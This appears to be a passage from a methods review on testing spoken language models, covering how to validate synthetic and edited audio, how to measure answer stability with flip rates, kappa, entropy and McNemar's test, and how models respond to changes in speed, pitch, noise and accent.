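The raters judged 75 to 86% of these clips fully correct, even though both recognisers had made at least one mistake in each. Wei and colleagues attribute these mistakes mainly to the recognisers and to homophones. A single mistake also raises the WER more in a short clip, and each answer option is its own clip, which can be one word long. If the option is "Nice", the French city, a recogniser may write "niece", which sounds the same. The WER is then 1.0 and the clip goes in the worst bin, although the voice pronounced the word correctly. The same error in the six-word France question would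 put that clip in the mildest bin above zero. Recognisers may also write "1" where the text has "one", which counts as an error unless the tester converts both to the same form.

A WER of 0 doesn't prove that the audio is good either, because a recogniser can use context to transcribe a slurred word that a listener would miss. The human raters heard no clips with a WER of 0. They also rated only pronunciation and intelligibility, so their ratings don't show whether a clip meant to have a Jeolla accent had one.

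If the zero bin is clean and the rated clips are typical of the other bins, about 0.6% of English clips and 2 to 3% of Chinese and Korean clips are faulty. A full question uses five clips, one for the question and four for the options. If the faults are spread at random, about 3% of English questions and 11% of Chinese and Korean ones would contain a faulty clip. These are probably overestimates, because the sampling gave the small, worst bins as much weight as the large, mild one. Bad audio could still explain a small part of any gap between languages.

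When a recogniser gets an altered recording wrong, it is safer to have a person decide whether to keep it than to delete it automatically. Many spoken language models use the encoder from Whisper, so the recordings that Whisper gets wrong are likely to include the ones that these models get wrong. Deleting them all would make the test easier, most of all for a cascade that uses Whisper as its recogniser.

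### Whether the edit changed the right thing

A recogniser's output doesn't show whether an edit moved pitch by the right amount or changed the loudness by accident. Li and colleagues checked this for ten properties of the voice, most of which had one setting to raise the property and one to lower it. They tried each setting on 24 recordings from 24 speakers and compared the result with a null resynthesis, a copy passed through the same software at zero strength.

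The original recording is a poor baseline because it has never been through the software. An edited copy differs from the original by the intended change plus whatever trace the software leaves. The null differs from it only by the trace. Comparing the edited copy with the null therefore cancels the trace and leaves the intended change:

edited − null = (original + change + trace) − (original + trace) = change

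A null made at zero strength works only if the software leaves the same artifacts as it does at full strength, and a phase vocoder doesn't. At the original speed the phases still line up, so there is little of the blurring that real speed changes cause. For pitch and speed, Li and colleagues also made a round-trip null, in which the software changes the recording and then changes it back.

With the extra control, Li and colleagues concluded that the software had caused an apparent effect of speaking rate. They played the edited recordings to Qwen2.5-Omni and used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to classify whether the speaker was in pain. Changing the speed reversed the probe's classification on 22% of recordings in one direction and 26% in the other. The difference between the fast and slow versions was small and uncertain, but their average had moved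 0.57 standard deviations towards "pain". If faster and slower speech had pushed the probe in opposite directions, the two shifts should have roughly cancelled. The effect of speaking rate was −1.84 measured against the ordinary null and 0.06 against the round-trip null.

In calibration, Li and colleagues passed a setting if it moved its target property by 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations of the speaker's normal variation and the software processed all 24 recordings. Seventeen of the 20 settings passed. The three that failed were meant to make a voice smoother by lowering jitter (uneven timing of the vocal-fold cycles), shimmer (uneven loudness of the cycles) or breathiness, but they moved these properties by only 0.18, 0.01 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model would have looked very stable under these edits because they changed so little. Raising the three properties worked better, but in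 9 to 10% of recordings, doubling the strength of the edit brought no further change, so Li and colleagues left all three properties out of the analysis.

The pause edits passed, with target shifts of 0.77 and −0.76, but they had the largest side effects of any setting. Shorter pauses shifted one measure of loudness by 3.55 standard deviations, second only to the shift from longer pauses. The pause edits were also the only ones that failed on any of the 760 test recordings, with four failures. They still passed because Li and colleagues reported side effects but did not use them to reject a setting.

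For edits to speed, pauses, loudness, variation in loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies, the largest unintended shift was bigger than the intended one in both directions. This is less serious than it sounds, because the unintended shift is the largest among dozens of features, and some features change together. For example, turning up the volume also raises measures of how fast the spectrum changes. A strict limit on side effects would rule out nearly every edit, so it makes more sense to publish the side effects and ask whether any could explain the result.

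Measurements should also be checked with a listening test, because a large measured difference can be hard to hear. For a separate experiment, Li and colleagues made pairs of recordings with an exaggerated difference in one property. One type of pair differed in voice quality by 5.15 standard deviations, but listeners in a pilot couldn't reliably tell the two recordings apart, so the researchers dropped it. On the five properties they kept, three listeners gave the right answer 98.7% of the time.

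### When an alignment error matters

Edits at a chosen word carry one more risk, because the word may not be where the aligner puts it. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) compares aligners on read sentences (the TIMIT corpus) and on conversation (Buckeye). WhisperX, a recogniser that also supplies word times, does far worse than the Montreal aligner:

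| Aligner and speech | Average error | Boundaries within 25 ms | Within 50 ms | Within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal 3.0, read | 20 ms | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| Montreal 3.0, conversation | 22 ms | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| WhisperX, read | 110 ms | 4% | 16% | 54% |
| WhisperX, conversation | 111 ms | 3% | 13% | 57% |

Training on boundaries marked by people can reduce the error further. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports that a version of Whisper trained this way had an average error of 10.5 milliseconds on TIMIT, a little over half the Montreal aligner's error in the same test.

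*FuseAlign* (2026) points out that an average doesn't show whether a particular cut goes through audible speech. In the France recording, "is" ends at 0.55 seconds and "the" lasts 110 milliseconds. If the aligner marks the end of "is" 100 milliseconds late, the pause meant for the phrase edge falls at 0.65 seconds, just before "the" ends and almost exactly where the other version has its pause. The model then receives nearly the same recording twice, and a tester would conclude that where the pause falls makes no difference.

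The same error can be harmless elsewhere. If the speaker left 300 milliseconds of silence between two words, a cut 100 milliseconds from either edge would fall in silence. An error of 20 milliseconds at the start of "capital" would probably do little damage too, because the "c" begins with a short closure before its burst.

Timing errors are harder to notice when they all go in the same direction. According to *FA-Bench* (2026), Whisper marks both the start and the end of words about 150 milliseconds early, so its word durations are still accurate to within 16 milliseconds. In the France recording, this bias would move the two pauses to 0.40 and 0.51 seconds, inside "What" and "is", so the experiment would compare two pauses that each split a word.

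Aligners make more large errors on spontaneous speech. In *ParlaSpeech 3.0*, Ljubešić, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) had a phonetician check 324 words from parliamentary recordings. Word times from a Montreal aligner trained on Croatian were off by more than 100 milliseconds, or missed the word entirely, in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for word times from a recogniser. The aligner had particular trouble with filled pauses, repetitions and repairs, so a tester who plans to add disfluencies should align the fluent recording first.

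Lengthening or deleting pauses requires checking the audio itself. *Acoustic gap placement in second-language read speech production* (Jahanbin, 2026) used the Montreal aligner to find gaps of at least 250 milliseconds between words in 115 readings of one passage. A gap counted as silence if it was on average at least 10 decibels quieter than the speaker's normal speech and at least half of it was silent. By this rule, 89.6% of gaps at punctuation marks and 83.3% of the others were silent. Jahanbin also inspected nine gaps by hand and found that all were real, but three had misplaced word boundaries. So a program that deleted every gap the aligner reported would sometimes delete breaths or quiet speech.

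### Whether synthetic speech can stand in for people

A synthetic recording can pass all of these checks and still be easier or harder to understand than a recording of a person. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with 200 VoiceBench questions that people had recorded on their own devices. They had text-to-speech software read the same questions and compared six voice assistants' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, on the two sets of recordings.

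The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, and only DiVA and LLaMA-Omni swapped places, so tau is (14 − 1)/15. But tau doesn't measure how much the scores changed. All six systems scored higher on synthetic speech. Five gained between 0.03 and 0.21 points, while VITA rose from 2.15 to 3.21 but came fifth both times.

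Chen and colleagues attribute the higher scores to noise in the home recordings, and suggest that VITA was affected most because its speech encoder had less training. If they are right about the noise, much of the gap comes from microphones and rooms, and a tester could imitate their effect by adding noise to synthetic speech.

The scores on individual questions agreed less well than the rankings. The correlation between a system's scores on the real and synthetic versions ranged from 0.39 to 0.71, with an average of 0.60. On another set of questions, scores for different synthetic voices had a similar average correlation of 0.58, so much of the disagreement may come from changing the recording at all.

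Accents are a bigger problem. Performance dropped more on real Indian and Philippine accents than on synthetic ones, and Chen and colleagues suspect that synthetic accents stay too close to standard English. The real and synthetic tests used different questions and different sets of accents, so comparing them doesn't show how much of a real accent the synthetic ones leave out. But a model's answers may stay stable across synthetic accents only because those accents are mild.

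Research on speech recognition has compared synthetic and human speech more directly. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, tested five recognisers with four text-to-speech systems. They counted a false alarm when a recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly but got the synthetic one wrong, and at least one other recogniser also failed on the synthetic one. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, use this study's figures to say that synthetic speech causes false alarms in 21 to 34% of cases.

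That range comes from the abstract, but the introduction gives 12.7% for Vosk, one of the five recognisers, so the full range is 13 to 34%. It is also unclear whether these are percentages of all synthetic recordings or only of the failed ones. The systems, which include the recognisers DeepSpeech and Wav2vec2, are old, and the rate depended heavily on the voice, from 17% for Google's to 32% for eSpeak's. The figure is good evidence that false alarms exist, but a poor estimate of how often they occur with current voices and spoken language models.

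Tuncer and colleagues also measured false alarms themselves, using 507 Turkish recordings, six recognisers and the synthesiser XTTS-v2. Depending on how closely the synthetic copy imitated the original recording, 23 to 29% of the combinations of recogniser and sentence had an error only in the synthetic version. These figures are similar to the older ones but measure something different, because they are shares of all combinations and include errors whether or not a second recogniser also failed. Synthetic speech can cause false alarms without being harder to recognise overall. The standard XTTS voice had a false-alarm rate of 24%, but its overall WER was 5.7 points lower than the real speakers'.

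Tuncer and colleagues measured the value of a synthetic test set by how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true error rate equally well. The 507 sentences in the standard XTTS voice matched only 9 real recordings. The best set used another synthesiser to clone each speaker's voice, then added the background noise and frequency balance of the original recording. It matched 122 real recordings with six recognisers (uncertainty range 49 to 239) and 70 with nineteen.

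Their check on the speaker's voice would also suit a stability test. Similarity has no natural pass mark, so pairs of real recordings of the same person serve as the baseline. A speaker-recognition model rated the similarity of these pairs at 0.70 on average. Clones from three synthesisers scored between 0.55 and 0.65 against the real speaker, and a standard voice scored 0.12.

Speed controls in text-to-speech software may also affect the quality of the speech. When Tuncer and colleagues set the XTTS clones to the speaking rate of the original recordings, the gap between the clones' WER and that of the real speech rose from 5.2 to 13.5 points. They couldn't tell whether the timing or the quality of the speech was responsible. A stability test that changes speed in this way would have the same problem.

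Clearly different systems mostly keep their ranking when synthetic speech replaces real recordings. In the experiments with a second synthesiser, Chatterbox, the six recognisers ranked in the same order on every synthetic version of the 507 sentences as on the real recordings. Tuncer and colleagues cite one exception, 2M-BELEBELE, in which replacing human recordings with synthetic ones made the ranking of three recognisers unreliable. Absolute scores do change, and so do the lists of questions that a model finds hard. The gap between scores on synthetic and real speech can also be much larger for unusual voices. In another study that Tuncer and colleagues cite, errors rose almost sixfold from synthetic to real children's speech.

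Comparisons within one synthetic voice are more reliable. If the same voice speaks the France question with and without a pause, both versions are equally artificial, so the artificial sound can't explain a changed answer. The pause could still have a different effect in a human recording if the synthetic voice makes the model more or less sensitive to it, as synthetic voices seem to do with accents.

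Wei and colleagues tested their conclusions by repeating part of BiasInEar with their three cloned voices. They measured how much each model's uncertainty about its answer shifted between accents and between orders of the answer options. For all five models, the order of the options caused a larger shift than the accent, with both the standard and the cloned voices. The models didn't keep their relative ranking, although Wei and colleagues say they did. Gemma 3n E2B was the most sensitive of the five to accent with the standard voices, at 0.125, and the least sensitive with the clones, at 0.027. Each accent had only one cloned speaker, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the speaker.

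Re-recording part of a test with human speakers takes little work and helps check that the results don't depend on synthetic speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark that tests whether audio models give in to users who contradict them. Three people recorded 100 of its 1,319 spoken arithmetic problems, and their recordings led to the same conclusions as the synthetic versions. A sample of 100 can expose a large artefact, but it could easily miss a difference of a few points.

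## Measuring whether answers stay the same

Once a test set has passed these checks, a tester runs the model on both versions of every question and compares the answers. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions from the original recordings and then from altered ones that keep the meaning:

| Answer to the original | Altered: right | Altered: same wrong answer | Altered: new wrong answer | Total |
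|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 138 | – | 12 | 150 |
| Wrong | 8 | 36 | 6 | 50 |
| Total | 146 | 36 | 18 | 200 |

Let n be the number of questions, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the notation used earlier, where f(x) is the model's answer, y(x) the correct answer and g the alteration:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = y(xᵢ)]

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(g(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

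Accuracy falls from 75% to 73%, a change of −2 points. Relative accuracy, the altered score divided by the original one, is 146/150 = 0.97. The flip rate, the share of changed answers, is (12 + 8 + 6)/200 = 13%. The two accuracy measures understate how many answers changed because eight gains offset most of the twelve losses, and the six switches between wrong answers don't affect accuracy.

Real models can keep nearly the same accuracy while their answers to individual questions change. In *AnchorPrompt*, reordering the answer options raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on one audio benchmark by 0.2 points, but the model kept its original answer on only 82.0% of questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before written questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark didn't change, but its chance of answering a given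 question correctly moved up or down by 4.3 points on average, after a correction for random variation.

The flip rate doesn't distinguish right answers that become wrong from wrong answers that become right, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the two separately. In the example, 12 of the 150 right answers became wrong (8%) and 8 of the 50 wrong answers became right (16%).

High accuracy also limits how often answers can flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) points out that every flip involves at least one wrong answer. The model above gave 104 wrong answers in its two runs, so at most 104 questions could have flipped. A model that was 95% accurate in both runs would have given 20 wrong answers, which caps its flip rate at 10%. Across 41 text models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate under reordered options fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation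 of −0.95. Ranking models by flip rate is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy.

Unusable output can also make a model look stable. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), a benchmark of animal sounds, the marking program could parse only 0.05% of one model's multiple-choice answers. If a tester counts all unparseable outputs as the same answer, such a model will almost never appear to change its answer.

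### When each question has many versions

*Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) uses two measures that work for any number of versions. The consistency rate is the share of pairs of versions that get the same answer, averaged over questions. The correctness rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. In the example, these are 87% and 69% (138/200). The correctness rate can fall but not rise as versions are added, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

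López and colleagues kept the recordings fixed and put the written answer options in all 24 possible orders. On MMSU, a speech benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy stayed between 62.0 and 63.4%, but the model answered only 40% of the questions correctly in every order.

Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P̄ is the share of pairs that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the model drew its answers at random in its usual proportions. It equals the sum of the squared shares of A, B, C and D. In the example, P̄ is 0.87. If the model chose each letter equally often, Pₑ would be 0.25 and κ would be 0.83. If it chose A 85% of the time and each other letter 5% of the time, the same 26 flips would give a κ of 0.52.

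This correction can make κ misleading or undefined when it is computed separately for each question, as Wei and colleagues do for BiasInEar, with up to 28 recordings per question. With 28 recordings, comparing the male and female voices gives 14 pairs. If the model answers B 27 times and C once, 13 of the 14 pairs agree (0.929). But B is so common that the agreement expected by chance is 0.931, so κ is −0.04, which would normally mean no agreement beyond chance. If all 28 answers are B, κ is 0 divided by 0.

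When the order of the options changes, a tester also has to compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters. A model that always picks "Paris" gives a different letter once the list is reversed. Wei and colleagues may have compared letters. They found mostly negative kappas for reversed options, although reversing the options never lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by more than 6.75 points.

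Their other two measures are based on entropy, which describes how spread out the answers to a question are:

H = −Σ p(o) log₄ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of answers that went to option o, and the sum runs over the four options. Suppose a model hears eight recordings of the France question. Eight answers of "Paris" give an entropy of 0, four of "Paris" and four of "Lyon" give 0.5, and two of each option give 1. Eight answers of "Lyon" also give 0, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

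APES, the average pairwise entropy shift, compares entropy between conditions, such as slow, normal and fast speech. With L conditions there are L(L − 1)/2 pairs, and

APES = the average of |Hⱼ − Hₖ| over all pairs of conditions j and k.

If the entropies for slow, normal and fast speech are 0, 0 and 0.5, the three differences are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and APES is 0.33. APES can miss a change in the answers because it only measures whether they become more or less scattered. A model that answers "Paris" to every slow recording and "Lyon" to every fast one has an entropy of 0 in both conditions, so its APES is 0 even though speed completely determines its answer.

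APES can also be well above 0 when the condition has no effect. Suppose a model answers "Paris" or "Lyon" with equal probability at any speed, and the tester plays two recordings at each of two speeds. The entropy at each speed is 0 if the two answers match and 0.5 if they don't. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected APES is 0.25. Testers therefore need to compare an APES value with what random variation alone would produce.

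### What McNemar's test can show

A common way to test a difference between two runs on the same questions is McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that went from right to wrong (b) or from wrong to right (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 8)² / (12 + 8) = 0.8

This version omits the continuity correction. The result is far below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the alteration tended neither to help nor to hurt, the 20 questions would split about evenly, and a split of 12 to 8 would not be unusual.

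That finding is about the direction of the changes and gives no reason to think that the answers were stable. If 50 answers had changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, half of all the answers would have changed, but the statistic would have been 0. If six had changed from right to wrong and none the other way, the flip rate would have been only 3%, but the statistic would have been 6, which is significant.

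Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) make this mistake in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*. They gave 24 text models four variants of 108 yes-or-no logic questions. All their McNemar tests had p-values above 0.1, and they concluded that the models' behaviour was mainly invariant. Yet they note that two models can each be 50% accurate without agreeing on a single answer. With 108 questions, there would then be 54 differences in each direction, and the McNemar statistic would be 0.

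### Flips without any alteration

Suppose the tester plays the 200 original recordings to the model a second time, and 10 of the answers (5%) differ from the first run. The alteration can't have caused those differences, so the tester should expect about 10 of the 26 flips (13%) in the main comparison just from rerunning the model. The alteration adds roughly 8 percentage points. If the repeat run had also produced 13%, there would be no evidence that the alteration had any effect.

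Some of this variation is deliberate. Most language models choose each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how much. Liu and colleagues ran VocalBench-DF at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness. At 0 the model should always choose the most probable token, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token that is. One changed token can change the rest of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences hardly affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The answers most likely to change on a repeat run are therefore those for which no option had a probability near 1, and a slight change of sound could change the same answers.

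With only one repeat run, a tester can estimate how many flips are due to chance but can't tell which ones. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the irrelevant text and 20 times with it. To find out how much instability chance alone would produce, they drew simulated "before" and "after" groups from the 20 answers to the unaltered question and calculated their measure on those groups. They then subtracted the result from the observed value. The same procedure would work with recordings.

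Synthetic speech adds its own random variation. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) found that when two systems generated the same speech again, the pitch movement in an utterance crossed a set threshold in 15 to 20% of statements and 3 to 7% of questions. A study of intonation that synthesises each version separately could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an edit.

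### Pairing and confidence intervals

These comparisons all match each altered recording with its original. The change in accuracy can be calculated without matching, but the uncertainty is then much larger because some questions are far harder than others. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −10.6 to +6.6 points if the two runs are treated as unrelated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models by taking the difference question by question, which here narrows the interval to −6.4 to +2.4 points. The interval for the flip rate is about 8 to 18%.

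A bootstrap gives such intervals without a separate formula for each measure. The program draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's original and altered answers together. It calculates the flip rate for this new set, repeats the process about 1,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

A test with 200 questions and four altered versions of each gives 800 comparisons, but these aren't independent, because a question that is hard for the model in one voice will often be hard in another. Resampling the 800 comparisons separately could make the confidence interval as narrow as half its correct width. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem for paraphrases by resampling whole questions, each with all its versions.

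Speakers can also need resampling. The study of intonation in speech synthesis had 90 recordings per condition but only ten speakers, and within one condition the success rate of its edits ranged from 22 to 100% depending on the speaker, so it resampled speakers. A test with two synthetic voices can support conclusions about those two, but resampling the questions won't show how much the results would differ with a third.

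### Relative accuracy when the original score is low

Relative accuracy lets a tester compare models that start at different accuracies, but it can make a small loss look large when the starting accuracy is low. When Liu and colleagues added repetitions, Mini-Omni's relative accuracy was 0.60 and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's was 0.91. Mini-Omni fell about 4.5 points from 11.26%, while Qwen3-Omni-Thinking fell about 5.5 points from 60.65%. The ratio correctly shows that Mini-Omni lost a larger share of its right answers, but it doesn't show that Mini-Omni had few right answers to begin with.

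Adding up the scores over all questions before dividing is safer than computing a ratio for each question. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a score that moves between 0.1 and 0.8. The fall counts as a drop of 87.5% and the equal rise as a gain of 700%, so averaging the two gives a large improvement. The ratio for a single question is also undefined if its original score is 0.

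Guessing causes a different distortion. Suppose a model scores 30% on four-option questions and an alteration reduces it to guessing, at 25%. Its relative accuracy is 0.83, the same as that of a model that falls from 90 to 75%. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) subtracts the chance score c from both:

R = 100 × (altered accuracy − c) / (original accuracy − c)

R is 0 for the model reduced to guessing and 77 for the other one. But R is still unreliable when the original score is near chance. If that score is 26%, the denominator is one percentage point, and one point of random variation can change R by 100. SPIRIT-LM scored below chance on *VoxEval*, so neither ratio is useful there.

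### How much of a score needs no listening

A model's answers can also stay the same because it doesn't need the recording to answer. López and colleagues gave three text-only language models the written questions and options from three audio benchmarks, without the audio. The best of them, Gemma 3 27B, scored 48.3% on MMAU, where guessing would give 25.7%. On MMAU's speech questions it scored 47.8%, higher than Audio Flamingo 2 scored with the recordings (45.1%). On another benchmark, MMAR, the other two models did no better than guessing.

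Questions like these lower the flip rate. If the model in the example could answer 80 of the 200 questions from the text, and none of those answers flipped, then all 26 flips came from the other 120 questions, which required listening. The flip rate among those 120 would be 22%.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the audio from the input of eight audio models. The models kept 60 to 72% of their full scores on three benchmarks. Guessing accounts for part of this, since a model that scores 65% with audio on four-option questions would keep 38% of that score by choosing at random.

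The result of such a control also depends on how readily a model guesses. *AnchorPrompt* found that, on silent recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 always chose an option, while Qwen3-Omni did so for 17 to 39% of questions, depending on the benchmark. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* found that text models' responses changed substantially when they were told that the audio was missing. A tester should therefore report refusals separately and use the same instructions for every model.

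This control is useful when the question or the options are written and the evidence is in the recording. If the whole France question is spoken, removing the audio also removes the question, and the model could answer "Paris" only by luck. A correct answer with the audio present therefore shows that the model recovered enough of the words, but not whether it registered the speaker's tone or a pause.

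### Pairing changes that matter with changes that don't

If a test measures only whether answers stay the same, a model that ignores the sound gets a perfect score. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore also includes changes that should alter the answer. It has 1,000 ten-second scenes built from recordings of everyday sounds, each with four yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs, how often, or in what order. It also has 3,000 altered scenes. Of these, 2,302 change only something like the background or loudness, so the answer should stay the same. The other 698 change the events themselves, for instance by removing a sound or reversing the order of two sounds.

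Five audio models changed their answers in 9.3 to 20.1% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same, and in 22.8 to 45.9% of cases where it changed. Every model therefore changed its answer more often when it should have, but still failed to do so in more than half of those cases.

The models rank differently on the two kinds of pair. Audio Flamingo Next lost the least accuracy under irrelevant changes, 1.25 points, but was the least responsive to relevant ones, at 22.8%. Qwen3-Omni lost the most accuracy, 5.62 points, but was the most responsive, at 45.9%. A test of stability alone would have ranked Audio Flamingo Next first, although it answered only 55% of the original questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

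The rate of changed answers can overstate responsiveness. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question changes between two scenes, a model that is wrong about the first and then switches is wrong about the second too, yet the switch counts in its favour. A stricter rule passes a model on a pair only if it gets both scenes right. A model that ignores the sound gives the same answer to the same written question, so it can never pass such a pair, while a model that guesses at random would pass a quarter of them.

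Morais and colleagues also estimated which parts of each recording influenced the answer by silencing half-second pieces and measuring how the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. In 67 to 73% of wrong answers, the sound in question had more influence per second than the recording as a whole, so most errors didn't come from overlooking the relevant moment. These estimates are rough for any single recording, so the researchers draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of them.

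The percentages don't transfer to speech, because counting door slams is a different task from recognising words and TRACE puts every question in writing. Speech tests can still pair a relevant change with an irrelevant one, provided both changes involve the same property of the sound. Replacing "France" with "Finland" in the recording shows whether a model follows the words, but a model could pass that test without detecting whether the speaker is calm or angry. The earlier pair of calm and angry recordings can test this. The model's answer should stay the same across the pair when the task is to answer the spoken question, and change when the task is to name the speaker's mood.

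*Hear2Act* (2026) applies a similar idea to spoken assistants. In each of its 480 scenarios, the way the user speaks should affect what the assistant does next. Each scenario also has a version that puts what the user's voice conveys into words. If a model acts correctly on the worded version but fails on the other, it probably has trouble with the tone of voice rather than the task.

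## Changes of speaker, accent, speaking rate and recording conditions

When only the voice or the room changes, most spoken language models score about the same until the change becomes large. Chen and colleagues provided much of the evidence in their VoiceBench tests, published in April 2026, on models from about 2024. They played altered recordings to five end-to-end models (DiVA, LLaMA-Omni, Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and VITA) and to one cascade, in which the recogniser Whisper transcribes the speech for the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

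### Scores that hold and then fall

Chen and colleagues tested changes in speed, pitch, volume and speaker age with 199 open-ended questions, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. To vary age, they used voice-cloning software to imitate one man and one woman from each age group between 20 and 80.

Scores stayed level over a range of settings, then dropped past a threshold. Speaking speed had the largest effect. Age, pitch and volume made little difference, except that extremely quiet speech lowered most models' scores and high-pitched speech lowered VITA's.

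This shape makes sense if a model mainly needs the words. A question about France still contains an audible "France" when it is slightly faster, so the answer stays the same until the word is too fast to recognise. But the average can stay level even if individual answers change.

Changing the synthetic voice had a modest effect, and the choice of speech synthesiser mattered more than whether the voice was male or female. Averaged over the six systems, answers scored 3.74 with Google's male voice and 3.78 with its female voice, compared with 3.45 and 3.57 for CosyVoice's male and female voices.

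Chen and colleagues then applied increasing levels of their simulated reverberation, compression, white noise and clipping to the same questions. The compression stores each sample with fewer bits, which makes the rounding errors larger and audible as distortion. For example, an 8-bit sample can take only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit sample.

These four kinds of degradation reduced performance more than changes of speaker did. The models with Whisper encoders declined at similar rates, while even mild reverberation often made VITA's answers nearly unintelligible. The cascade was slightly more robust than the end-to-end models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that transcription filters out some of the noise.

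That advantage doesn't hold for every task. *DUPAR* (2026) compares two ways of finding relevant passages for a spoken query: searching from the audio and searching from a transcript. With clean speech, both scored about 0.88 for getting relevant passages into the top ten results. With noise at 5 decibels, the audio search scored 0.86 and the transcript search scored 0.61.

Real recordings often have several kinds of degradation at once. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tests speech recognisers for financial voice assistants on British accents. Their average word error rate was 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with overlapping speech. Combining degradations raised it to 28.6%. Testing one degradation at a time can therefore overstate a model's robustness in places where several occur together, such as a noisy kitchen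 with a cheap microphone.

### Why tests disagree about speed and pitch

Cui and colleagues got a different result for pitch in *VoxEval*. They took multiple-choice questions spoken in one synthetic voice, "alloy", and altered each recording with a randomly chosen setting. Speeds ranged from half to double the original. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25.

| Condition | GLM-4-Voice | Moshi | Whisper + Llama 3.1 8B |
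|---|---|---|---|
| Original "alloy" voice | 37.63 | 12.16 | 55.25 |
| Five other voices (lowest to highest) | 36.42–38.15 | 11.53–12.98 | 53.75–55.29 |
| Changed speed | 34.69 | 10.13 | 54.16 |
| Changed pitch | 33.45 | 6.09 | 45.69 |
| Background noise | 36.95 | 10.18 | 55.51 |
| Other recording effects, such as echo and clipping | 37.28 | 10.51 | 55.11 |
| Fillers, slips and other changes of wording | 36.43 | 11.87 | 55.73 |

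Pitch changes reduced accuracy the most for all three systems. GLM-4-Voice and the cascade each lost about a third of their accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Moshi and the other three end-to-end models in the test already scored below chance, so their drops may mean only that they gave fewer answers in the required form.

The results may disagree because the two teams changed pitch in different ways. Chen and colleagues used speech-synthesis software to generate a higher or lower voice, while Cui and colleagues edited finished recordings. Pitch-shifting software leaves artefacts, and some methods also shift the resonances that distinguish vowels. *VoxEval* has no null resynthesis (a copy processed with no intended change), so its results can't separate the effect of pitch from the effect of the software.

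Averaging may explain the difference in the speed results. Chen and colleagues raised the speed step by step, which reveals a threshold, while Cui and colleagues averaged mild and extreme speeds into one score. If the cascade failed only near double speed, few questions would be affected and the average would barely change.

Cui and colleagues also found that accuracy in a single subject often differed by more than 10 points between conditions, even when the overall score changed by only 1 or 2. Some of that difference is chance, because the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions, and a model at 37% accuracy could easily differ by several points between two runs. Taking the largest difference across several voices widens the gap further.

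Two tests by Wei and colleagues also support the finding that speed matters. They played their cloned English voices at 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times normal speed, and at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal loudness. In every model they tested this way, changing the speed shifted the uncertainty of the answers more than changing the loudness did.

For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded people discussing research papers and measured transcription errors. At normal speed, Phi-4, which can also answer spoken questions, had a word error rate of 8.6% for the Australian speaker and 9.0% for the Indian speaker. At 1.5 times the speed, these rates rose to 20.8% and 16.2%. Speed affected the error rate more than the choice of speaker did, but with only one speaker per accent, the test shows little about accents.

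Speed probably has this effect partly because many models divide sound into steps of fixed length. At double speed, the two-second France question reaches Qwen2-Audio's language model as about 25 vectors instead of 50, so each vector covers twice as much speech. A change of volume is much easier to correct because it only multiplies every sample by the same number.

### Accent, voice and language

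Chen and colleagues tested real accents with 553 short factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 regions. Each system's scores were about the same for American, British and Australian speech, but noticeably lower for speech from northern India, southern India and the Philippines. The cascade did best and Mini-Omni worst.

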